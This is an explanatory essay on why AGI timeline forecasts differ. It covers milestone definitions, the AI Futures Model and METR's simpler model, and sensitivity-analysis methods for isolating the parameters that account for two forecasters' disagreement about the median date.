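# Which parameters drive disagreement about AGI timelines, and how changing them together moves the median

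## What a timeline forecast contains and why forecasts differ

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The best-known target is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. People who follow the same news give dates for AGI that are years or even decades apart.

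A forecast needs a milestone, which is a defined event whose date is uncertain, and a probability distribution, which assigns chances to the dates on which the event might happen. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. It is a useful summary because the latest dates in the distribution barely affect it. If a forecaster moves the slowest tenth of all scenarios from the 2050s to the 2150s, the median doesn't change, but the average date moves about ten years later. A forecaster who thinks the event may never happen can still give a median date, as long as they put the chance of that below 50%.

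### Milestones and measures

AGI is loosely defined, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more capable system, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), as an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers. Told only to make the next model better, a SAR would choose the experiments, run them and learn from the results as well as the company's best researcher.

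Forecasts of these events use a few measures of progress. One is effective compute, which is training compute (the computing power used to make a model) multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A developer who doubles the hardware and halves the computation needed for a given ability has four times the effective compute. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a small model from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compute grows 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, so effective compute grows 13x. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute grows roughly 10x a year. Over three years, these rates compound to about 2,200x and 1,000x respectively.

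Time horizon measures the length of task an AI can handle. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against that length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, however long the AI itself takes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

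Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up work. An engineer who uses AI to finish an eight-hour job in four hours has an uplift of 2x. The figure depends on the baseline, which can be work without AI or work with an older model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, a speed-up of 1.8x over the older model.

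### How far apart the forecasts lie

Sarma and colleagues found that central estimates for the arrival of AGI vary widely between groups. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some AI lab leaders expected AGI within one to four years, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave medians of 2047 and 2116 for two differently worded milestones. Much of this spread is hard to interpret because the respondents were not all predicting the date of the same event.

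The AI Futures authors make a cleaner case. In August 2026 three of them published forecasts for one milestone, the AC, using one model.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

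The medians span 26 months. That is a real difference for anyone making plans, though it is milder than it sounds: Lifland gives Kokotajlo's median date somewhere between a 10% and a 50% chance of proving late enough, and Kokotajlo leaves a little over 10% for arrival after Lifland's. The late ends of the distributions are another matter, with 40 years between the two men's 90% dates. A comparison of medians says nothing about that. (The dates themselves have since aged; by November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought a SAR likely in 2027.)

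### Five sources of disagreement

A gap between two medians can come from the milestone, the data, the structure of the model, the values of its parameters, or adjustments the forecaster makes after running the model.

Forecasters can describe a milestone in the same words but mean different things. Until August 2026, the AI Futures authors had not settled whether they were forecasting what would actually happen, including government intervention, or what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials implied the first, but some of them were explicitly assuming the second, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They have since agreed on the second. Two people who share every belief about technology could still disagree by years if they differ on which of these they are forecasting.

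Forecasters can also disagree because data are sparse where they matter most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Estimates of uplift also differ widely. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4x, whereas a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

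Still, shared data do not make forecasts converge. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new measurements and revised parameters moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Each had moved by about two years in total, but they were still about two years apart.

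Structure means which quantities a model contains and how they affect one another. The AI Futures Project replaced its own model in December 2025. With every parameter at Lifland's median estimate, the version of the old model where growth in time horizons speeds up had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than AC. The new model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one of the five years to new parameter values, about one to slower assumed growth in compute and staff, and about three to changes in how the model worked. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns to software research, overstated how much AI helps along the way, and left out the computing power that experiments use.

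A model's structure also limits which disagreements it can represent. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and METR's simpler model has 8. One of the 33 sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the last, and METR reports that changing it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model does not use time horizons, so two people who disagree about this parameter could not express their disagreement in that model.

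A parameter is a number that a model takes as input. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple model with only three: uplift today, uplift at the AC, and the time in which uplift minus one doubles. (Subtracting one leaves just the gain, since an uplift of 1x means no help.) The wait is then

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a multiplier of 2x today and 20x at the AC, with the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubling every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028. This is a median-parameter date, meaning the date a model gives when every parameter is set to its median, and it may differ from the median of the full distribution.

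The formula has so few inputs that the effect of each is easy to see. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, had suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed slower growth. That choice makes the forecast half a year later than the November 2027 date the formula gives at 3.5 months. Raising the uplift at the AC from 20x to 32x, the figure from the full AI Futures model, sounds like a bigger change but delays the forecast by only three and a half months. When forecasters defer to one another in this way, their parameter values also end up closer together than their own readings of the evidence.

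Forecasters also adjust the model's results, so comparing their parameters doesn't fully explain why their forecasts differ. An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view after allowing for what the model leaves out, and this adjustment can change the forecast as much as many disputes about parameters do. In December 2025 the model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August 2026 Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his median earlier by one month.

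### Which disagreements last

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast put the median for transformative AI around 2050, has sorted disagreements about timelines by how hard they are to settle. In her example, Bob disputes Alice's date. The disagreement is easiest to settle when Bob knows more about one input. If he has studied hardware and can show that it will improve faster than Alice assumed, she will often accept his number. It is harder, but usually tractable, when Bob has modelled in detail something that Alice only guessed at, such as how revenue from early AI systems pays for further research. Alice may hesitate to change her forecast because her model might err in the other direction somewhere else, and the two errors might cancel. The disagreement is hardest to settle when both know the same facts but weigh them differently. Bob can reframe the question or trace it back to a deeper difference,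 but progress is likely to be slow.

In Cotra's experience, most large and persistent disagreements about AI timelines are clashes of judgment, tied to dozens of other differences in outlook. To make progress on these, she has suggested bets on nearer events, though she warns that people fear losing on a technicality, and surveys of a group whose judgment the other person respects. She also suspects that people neglect disputes about facts and modelling, where progress is easier, because the clashes of judgment seem more important.

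This is one forecaster's impression, but the AI Futures group's record fits it rather well. Faults in the group's old model made a difference of about three years, more than the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland in August 2026, yet the group corrected them once it found them. The gap between the two men has persisted despite a shared model and several rounds of shared evidence. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

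### Crux parameters

A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update asked why Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ, whether a few key disagreements explain the difference, and how large those disagreements are. Answering these questions requires finding the crux parameters, which are the parameters that strongly affect the forecast and whose values the forecasters disagree about.

A parameter can meet one condition without meeting the other. A forecaster who says 32x where Kokotajlo says 20x disagrees with him, but in the simple uplift model the difference moves the forecast by less than four months. If two forecasters both put the doubling time at five months, that parameter explains none of the gap between their forecasts, even if it affects the result more than any other. The parameter for whether time-horizon doublings get easier meets both conditions, since it can move the AC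 date by two decades and, as Lifland and colleagues note, people disagree about it strongly.

"Crux" often has a broader meaning than "crux parameter". For Sarma and colleagues, it covers questions such as whether larger versions of today's AI architectures will suffice for AGI. A crux parameter is a number that one can change before running the model again. One sets it to an optimistic value, which brings the milestone earlier, or a pessimistic one, which brings it later, and records how far the median moves. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" refer only to timing here, not to whether early arrival would be good.

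The method is meant to divide the 26-month gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts into the months that come from the doubling time, from the bend in the trend, and from adjustments that no parameter captures. It cannot determine whose doubling time is right. Cotra expects the most persistent disputes to be matters of judgment. In those cases, the two forecasters may never agree on a parameter's value, but they can agree on how many months their disagreement over it shifts the forecast, provided they are forecasting the same event with the same model.

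## Agreeing on the milestone and the model

Before comparing parameters, forecasters need to check that they are forecasting the same event under the same conditions. The 2023 survey's medians of 2047 and 2116 give some idea of how far apart dates can be when the questions differ.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of these researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. They asked 774 when it would be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and that combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

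The respondents expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years after they could beat people at every task, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Both questions told people to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, but only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake in their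 summary of the survey for RAND, where they describe the 2116 estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave chances put it 34 years away. Two forecasters who agree about AI could therefore have medians further apart than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's just because they worked them out in these different ways.

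### Conditions attached to the date

A date also depends on what the forecaster assumes about politics. Since August 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters have assumed that no government slows AI development. The project considers dates based on this assumption more informative than dates that try to allow for every possible degree of slowdown.

Halstead's forecast shows how much this matters. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, he gave the AC a 50% chance by January 2029, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose he also saw a one-in-six chance that governments would hold the AC back beyond January 2030. His overall probability of an AC by then would be five sixths of 60%, or 50%, so his median would move a year later. If he instead saw a three-in-eight chance of a slowdown lasting past January 2035, his probability by that date would be five eighths of 80%, also 50%, and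 his median would move six years later without any change in his technical views.

The assumption also affects how to read the result. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they urged the industry to pause. These positions are consistent, but quoting the year without the condition makes their warning look like an unconditional prediction.

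Forecasters also need to agree on which stage they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The AC belongs to the first stage, so an AI company could have one for months before outsiders noticed.

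### What counts as an Automated Coder

A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected that the AC is defined by a choice no company will face. If Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about whether an AC had arrived, they couldn't settle it by imagining one company that fired its engineers and another that gave up AI, because both would fall behind their competitors. By the time a company could obviously do without its engineers, AI would be well past the threshold. Layoffs could do anything from ruin a company to barely affect it, and the reader couldn't tell which point in that range the authors meant.

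One of the authors acknowledged these weaknesses and asked, "got a better idea?" All the alternatives they had considered had seemed worse. Another reader suggested waiting until spending on AI reached a certain fraction of the payroll. An accountant could check that, but a company might spend as much on AI as on engineers and still need the engineers.

The model uses a firmer definition, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives in a footnote. If an AC existed today, it would be as productive on its own, with 5% of an AI company's computing power, as the company's human coders working without any AI. This definition specifies the comparison and the resources, but the milestone still can't be observed, because no leading company will stop using AI to measure how productive its coders are without it.

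It also leaves room for disagreement about what the coders' work consists of. In April, Kokotajlo thought an AC would need a time horizon of one year at an 80% success rate, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years. Lifland attributed the gap mostly to Kokotajlo expecting an AC to get by with lower reliability and counting the relevant tasks as shorter, partly because they disagree about how to measure a task that many people do in parallel. This sounds to me more like a dispute about the job description than about AI progress, and writing down some sample tasks might narrow it before anyone changes the model.

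### Inside the AI Futures Model

Once the forecasters agree on the event, they need a model that turns their parameters into a date. The AI Futures Model starts from two projections made outside it, one for the leading company's computing power and one for its human workforce. Growth in both slows in later years. The projections are fairly rough, and Halstead noted in August that they had not changed since December, although he had since come to expect more investment. The model divides the computing power among training new AIs, running experiments and running AI coders.

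The model then calculates how much coding gets done. Progress on one kind of coding task is a poor substitute for progress on another, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit how fast the whole job gets done. In the simplest version, AI does its share of the tasks instantly and people spend all their time on the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, the work goes twice as fast, and if it can do 90%, the work goes ten times as fast. The full model lets tasks substitute for one another slightly. It also accounts for the difficulty of working in parallel, so a hundred times as many coders speed the work up only about tenfold.

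Code is useful to researchers because it lets them run experiments, which also take computing power. Extra coders therefore help less and less if the computing power stays the same. What the company learns depends as well on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing lessons from them. Together these make up research effort, which improves software efficiency at the rate

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β.

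The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the company needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

Better software raises effective compute, which determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. By default the curve levels off at 105%, although the actual share cannot exceed 100%. A curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach full automation, and the authors find it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks.

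As the share rises, coding speeds up, the company runs more experiments, software improves faster, and effective compute rises further, which raises the share again. The AC arrives when effective compute reaches the level at which AI can do the full range of coding tasks alone. A forecaster can therefore expect an early AC because they think effective compute will rise quickly or because they think the required level is low.

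### Three anchors for the required level

No one has observed the required level, so the authors infer it from a measure they can extrapolate, which they call an anchor. Until August 2026 their only anchor was time horizon. They extended METR's trend and guessed how long a task an AC would have to be able to complete. They then added uplift and revenue as anchors.

The uplift anchor works less directly. A forecaster enters today's uplift and how long the gain from AI takes to double. Together with an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, these determine the automation curve, and the model calculates the level at which the curve reaches 100%. For revenue, the authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by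 about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, so their median estimates for its current rate are 5x to 7x a year. They then guess how much a company with an AC would earn.

| Anchor | How measurable it is | How clear the value at the AC is |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR tests models on tasks with known or estimated human times, but long tasks are expensive to build | Very unclear; estimates have ranged from 1 year to 125 years |
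| Uplift | Poorly measured; estimates in 2026 ranged from 1.04x to 4x | Clearer; 20x in Kokotajlo's estimate, 32x in the full model |
| Revenue | Companies count it in dollars, but it reflects much besides capability | Unclear; forecasters have to guess |

Uplift is clearer than time horizon when both are compared in doublings. Time horizons of one year and 125 years are about seven doublings apart, while going from an uplift of 20x to 32x raises the gain from 19 to 31, or about 0.7 of a doubling. The authors give uplift the most weight mainly for this reason and because they think its growth will stay closer to a steady exponential. The data on uplift are worse, but time horizon may lose that advantage, since Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizon by 2027.

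Readers of the August update questioned whether uplift measures the right thing. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, one pointed out that a multiplier on engineers' work doesn't necessarily show what happens without engineers, because any number times zero is zero. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much remains. The reader answered that implementing a component someone else has planned is different from planning the whole system at a manager's request, and that top coders might get well past 32x before any manager could do without them.

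The simple rule from the previous section can be used to quantify this objection. If AI's share of the work takes no time, an uplift of 20x means that AI does 95% of the tasks, and 32x means about 97%. The objection concerns the remaining few per cent. Using the uplift anchor means assuming that these tasks will be automated at roughly the pace the earlier ones suggest, and a forecaster who disagrees should say so before comparing doubling times.

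Revenue can overstate or understate gains in capability. Some readers noted that it could keep rising through wider adoption and generous financing without any improvement in capability, and another noted that competition could hold it down even as capability improved. The authors concede that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

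### What the agreement between anchors is worth

All three anchors gave similar AC dates in August 2026. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and it made him slightly more confident in the result. The AI Futures Project calls the agreement somewhat encouraging but admits that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

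The three dates are not independent measurements, because they all depend on the same projections of computing power and staff and the same assumptions about research. An anchor sets only the level of effective compute that an AC requires. If investment in computing power dries up in 2028, all three dates will move later.

The same person also chose the inputs for all three anchors. Someone who feels AI is moving fast will tend to pick a short doubling time for uplift and a modest time horizon for the AC, even without calculating anything. Lifland had the same three anchors, but his final median was 26 months later than Kokotajlo's. This suggests that the anchors don't determine the date by themselves, though some of the gap may come from his weights and later adjustments.

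So the agreement is decent evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs about task lengths, speed-ups and sales are consistent with one another, but much weaker evidence that they are right. A better test would be to give each anchor to a different person and keep them from seeing one another's dates until the end.

As another check, one that relies less on the model, Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared events with their scenario *AI 2027* and judged that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has an AC at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after its publication in spring 2025. At 75% of that pace, the AC would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. His median of November 2027 falls between these dates, although the scenario is his own work too. Despite this agreement, the model underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research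 by November 2026.

### Detailed and simple models

People also disagree about whether a forecasting model should have as many as 33 parameters. The authors defend this level of detail, arguing that a plain extrapolation of METR's trend leaves out things that could change it, such as slower growth in computing power or faster research with AI's help. Including these in a model makes the reasoning visible and lets anyone who disagrees with a guess change it. The authors acknowledge that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

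Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's eight-parameter alternative, finds the detailed approach admirable and somewhat necessary. But he warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting (matching accidents in the data) and harder to understand. For example, he finds the 105% ceiling on the automation curve somewhat arbitrary. A forecaster who wants to check the model has to judge that number and dozens of others, or trust the people who chose them.

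The history of the AI Futures group's own models gives evidence both for and against big models. The group had not realised that its old model ignored diminishing returns to research, and a bug caused about half of the model's overestimate of AI's early help. Mistakes like these are easier to miss in a big model. Part of the problem, though, was that the old model was too simple, and adding the computing power for experiments moved the date by about a year. The new model has needed repairs too. In August 2026 the group removed an approximation that ignored the help AI was already giving researchers, because it would have made the forecasts too early.

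One would normally settle such an argument by testing both models on past data. Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible for his model, because its main effect is the automation of AI research and there was hardly any before 2025. The larger model has the same problem. It would help, though slowly, if independent institutions challenged the core assumptions of influential models, published sensitivity analyses and compared predictions with outcomes as they came in, as Sarma and colleagues recommend.

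The best model for explaining a disagreement is probably the smallest one that includes everything the two forecasters disagree about. The three-parameter uplift formula is enough for a dispute over how fast uplift is growing, but not for one over whether investment in computing power will stall.

### When each side rejects the other's model

If forecasters can't agree on a model, they should run both, because a parameter that matters a lot in one may matter much less in the other. In the AI Futures group's old model, assuming that time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, instead of speeding up, moved the superhuman coder date from January 2027 to September 2028, a delay of 20 months. In the new model, the same change delayed Kokotajlo's AC date by five years, to 2034. The two runs used different people's estimates and slightly different milestones, so the comparison is loose, but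 the difference is large enough to take seriously.

The two forecasters each enter their own values into both models, which produces four medians. If one forecaster's median differs between the models, the difference comes from the models' structure, and they should report it in months as a separate crux. If the gap between the forecasters is about the same in both models, they can set structure aside and look for the parameters that cause the gap.

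Kwa's model forecasts the automation of 99% of AI research and development, which includes much more than coding, so his date of 2032 does not contradict an earlier date for the AC. Some parameters in one model will have no counterpart in the other, and it is better to list these than to invent values for them.

Lifland and colleagues made a similar comparison in November 2026, of five simple methods with a version of their full model that kept only the simulations matching recent evidence. The filtered model gave a median date of February 2027 for the SAR. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated put it in late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that AI company staff reported put it in mid-2028. The methods used different data, so model structure does not explain all of the roughly sixteen months between the earliest and latest dates. But the same people were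 forecasting the same milestone, and reporting only one method's date would have hidden the spread.

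## Finding the few parameters that matter

Two people who use the AI Futures Model could disagree about 33 parameters, but most of those disagreements would have little effect on the timeline. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) describes a rule of thumb, called the sparsity of factors, that very often only a few of a system's inputs have much effect on a given output. Sensitivity analysis identifies those inputs. Some methods take a minute and others take a day, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

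### Changing one parameter at a time

The quickest method is to run the model once with every parameter at its central value, then run it twice more for each parameter, once at a low value and once at a high one, with the others kept at their central values. For 33 parameters that makes 67 runs. One run of the AI Futures Model took about a second on the project's website, according to its developers' comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, so all 67 would take just over a minute. The forecaster then draws a horizontal bar for each parameter, from the earliest date in its runs to the latest, and puts the longest bar at the top. This chart is called a tornado diagram because it narrows towards the bottom.

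The three-parameter uplift formula can be calculated by hand. With Kokotajlo's values (2x today, 20x at the AC and a doubling time of five months), the wait is 21 months, and the bars around that figure are as follows.

| Parameter | Values tried | Months to the AC | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 4x to 1.2x | 13 to 33 | 20 months |
| Doubling time | 3.5 to 6.5 months | 15 to 28 | 13 months |
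| Uplift at the AC | 12.5x to 32x | 18 to 25 | 7 months |

For today's uplift, the highest value is Anthropic's survey average and the lowest is the top of METR's range. The other two ranges are cruder because one end of each is a single published alternative to Kokotajlo's value, and the other end is set equally far from his value in the opposite direction.

Someone who distrusted both the survey and METR's study might try a range of 1.5x to 2.5x for today's uplift. That would shrink the top bar to eight months and put the doubling time first. A bar's length depends on both how widely the analyst varies the parameter and how strongly the date responds to it, so a range that is too narrow can push an important parameter down the chart.

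A bigger weakness is that the method never changes two parameters together. If each of 33 parameters can be low or high, there are about 8.6 billion combinations, and the bar chart includes none of them. Razavi and colleagues consider this kind of analysis appropriate only in very specific circumstances, though people use it much more widely. According to the introductory guide *Sensitivity Analysis*, it underestimates the importance of parameters whose effects depend on one another. In the uplift formula, it can either underestimate or overestimate a parameter's importance. The doubling time's bar is 13 months long if uplift today is 2x, but it would be 20 months at 1.2x and 8 months at 4x.

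### Letting the other parameters vary

A better method takes account of the forecaster's uncertainty about everything else. It uses the conditional median,

m_i(x) = median(Y | X_i = x),

where Y is the arrival date and X_i is the parameter under study. The forecaster fixes that parameter at x, draws all the others at random from their distributions, runs the model a few thousand times and notes the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. Repeating this for several values of x gives a curve. If the curve is flat, the parameter hardly affects the median. If it is steep, the parameter deserves an argument.

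Another version takes less computing time. The forecaster runs the model 10,000 times with all the parameters varying, sorts the runs by the value of one parameter, cuts them into slices and takes the median of each slice. The forecaster can then sort the same runs again for every other parameter. At one second per run, this would take just under three hours.

The two versions can give different answers when parameters are correlated. The AI Futures Project built in correlations between its parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. Taking a slice of runs with fast coding progress therefore also selects for fast progress in taste, so the effect measured for coding includes some of the effect of taste. Fixing the coding parameter by hand avoids this, which suits two people who disagree only about coding. Razavi and colleagues note that nearly all sensitivity analyses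 assume uncorrelated inputs, and warn that ignoring correlations can bias the results or make them wrong.

One of the curves for the uplift formula can be calculated without simulation. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the number of doublings is independent of the doubling time, the conditional median wait is the doubling time multiplied by the median number of doublings. With a median of 4.25 doublings, each extra month of doubling time adds 4.25 months to the median wait.

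### Dividing up the variance

The standard tools in many other fields are variance-based indices. Variance measures spread by taking each run's distance from the average date, squaring it, and averaging the squares. The indices divide this total among the parameters. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, a paper on software for calculating them, define two that matter most. The first-order index is

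S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) ÷ Var(Y),

where E means the average. To calculate it, one finds the average date for each value of X_i, measures how much those averages vary, and divides by the variance of all the dates. The result is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the parameter's true value. The total index is

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except X_i]) ÷ Var(Y).

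T_i also includes the effects that the parameter has only in combination with others. If T_i is zero, the forecaster can fix the parameter at any value in its range.

Suppose a milestone arrives in 2040 if two parameters are both slow and in 2032 otherwise, and each parameter independently has an even chance of being slow. The mean arrival date is 2034 and the variance is 12. Each parameter's first-order index is one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, which counts toward both total indices, so each total index is two thirds. A table of only first-order indices would omit that interaction.

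All this takes more computing. The usual method needs N × (k + 2) runs, where N is the number of sample points and k is the number of parameters. With 1,000 points and 33 parameters, that is 35,000 runs, which would take nearly ten hours at one second per run. Puy and colleagues think modellers avoid such methods partly because of their "destructive honesty": the uncertainty they uncover can be so wide that the model is useless for making policy.

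### Why variance suits arrival dates badly

Extra computing also does not solve the problem that arrival dates cannot be much earlier than today but can be extremely late. In December 2025, Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so his median was five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, one author expected that it would on average. However, the author said the uncertainty could grow if timelines appeared longer, because it would be spread over more years in the right tail, where computing power and staff grow more slowly.

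Variance gives that tail a lot of weight because it squares each run's distance from the average. A run fifty years from the average counts a hundred times as much as one five years away. Puy and colleagues themselves acknowledge that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are highly skewed.

Ranking parameters by their share of the variance can mislead, as an invented example shows. The pace of progress spreads the arrival date evenly between 2028 and 2032, and in 2% of runs progress also stalls, which delays arrival by 100 years. The stall accounts for over 99% of the variance. Yet ruling it out would make the median only about two weeks earlier, while changing the pace can move the median by four years. An analyst who ranked the parameters by variance would tell two forecasters to argue about the stall, even if their medians differed entirely because of the pace.

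The ranking also depends on how long a stall lasts, which hardly anyone would claim to know. If a stall lasts ten years instead of 100, its share of the variance falls to about 60%, although the median stays the same. If progress never recovers, the run has no arrival date and the analyst cannot calculate the variance. The analyst could assign such runs a date of 2100 or 2200, but the indices would depend on that choice.

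We can calculate a median without pretending anything about these runs, because it only matters that they finish after the halfway point. The same is true of other quantiles, such as the 10% and 90% dates, which also show effects that the median misses. In the invented case, the stall moves the 99% date from 2032 to 2130, which would matter to someone planning for a very slow world. Some methods reviewed by Razavi and colleagues avoid variance by comparing the whole distribution of results before and after fixing a parameter. These methods are useful for finding parameters that affect any part of the forecast, but when people disagree about the median, it is better to measure the effect on the median itself.

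### Testing for a crux

Nothing so far has used the values that the two forecasters actually hold. If they give a parameter the values x_A and x_B, its importance to their disagreement is

|m_i(x_A) − m_i(x_B)|.

We can measure how much a parameter matters to a disagreement between two people by replacing one person's value with the other's and seeing how far the median moves. A crux parameter must affect the date and be one the two people disagree about, and the median moves little if either condition fails.

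Suppose two people using the uplift formula put today's uplift at 1.8x and 2.2x, and the doubling time at four and six months. Their difference over today's uplift changes the forecast by about three months, while their difference over the doubling time changes it by eight and a half. Debating today's uplift would therefore be a poor use of their time, even though it had the longest bar in the chart.

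How much a parameter matters can depend on whose beliefs about the other parameters are used. If one forecaster expects three more doublings before the AC and the other expects six, a two-month difference in doubling time moves the AC's arrival by six months using the first forecaster's estimate and twelve using the second's. Both figures are correct, and the forecasters should report both.

They should also check how much of the result is noise, because a median from a few hundred random runs shifts a little each time. If repeating the calculation with new random draws moves the median by two months, a parameter that seems to move it by two months may not be a crux. If their 90% dates are much further apart than their medians, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's were in August 2026, they can run the same test on the 90% dates.

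### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa used conditional medians in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. His model is small enough for a reader to see why each parameter matters or doesn't. It has three equations. One is for research output:

research output = [staff ÷ (1 − automated share)]^α × (computing power)^ζ.

In the square brackets, Kwa uses the simple rule from the previous section, in which AI's share of the tasks takes no time, so automating 75% of them makes 100 researchers as productive as 400. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. They add up to between 0.8 and 1, so doubling both inputs at most doubles the output.

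Research output then improves software in the same way as in the AI Futures Model, with the same exponent β. The last equation links effective compute to the automated share through an S-shaped curve. The parameter v sets the curve's steepness, and Kwa calls 1/v automation slowness. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, which is 4.5x at the low end of his range for 1/v and 67x at the high end. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so he forecasts 99% automation.

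| Input | Kwa's assumption | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Large |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 | Large |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Modest |
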